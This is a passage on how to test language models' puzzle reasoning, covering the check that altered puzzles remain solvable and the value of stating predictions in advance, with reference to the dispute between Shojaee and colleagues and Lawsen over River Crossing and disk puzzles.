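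Testers should also check that every altered item has a solution. In River Crossing with six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A simple program could have searched them all and found that the puzzle had no solution. Language puzzles need human solvers for this check. Khouja and colleagues asked two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists, who confirmed that the respelled puzzles in the human trial could still be solved by the same steps. Both already knew the original puzzles, so solvers who had never seen them would be a stricter check.

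Finally, researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they run the test, including which items should become harder and which wrong answers should appear. Either side in the puzzle dispute may be right, but neither had said in advance what result would change its mind. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models had to list their moves repeatedly, which put the output limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After he corrected this, the limit rose to 12 or 13, and he attributed the failures to the models stopping early instead. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and kept their conclusion.
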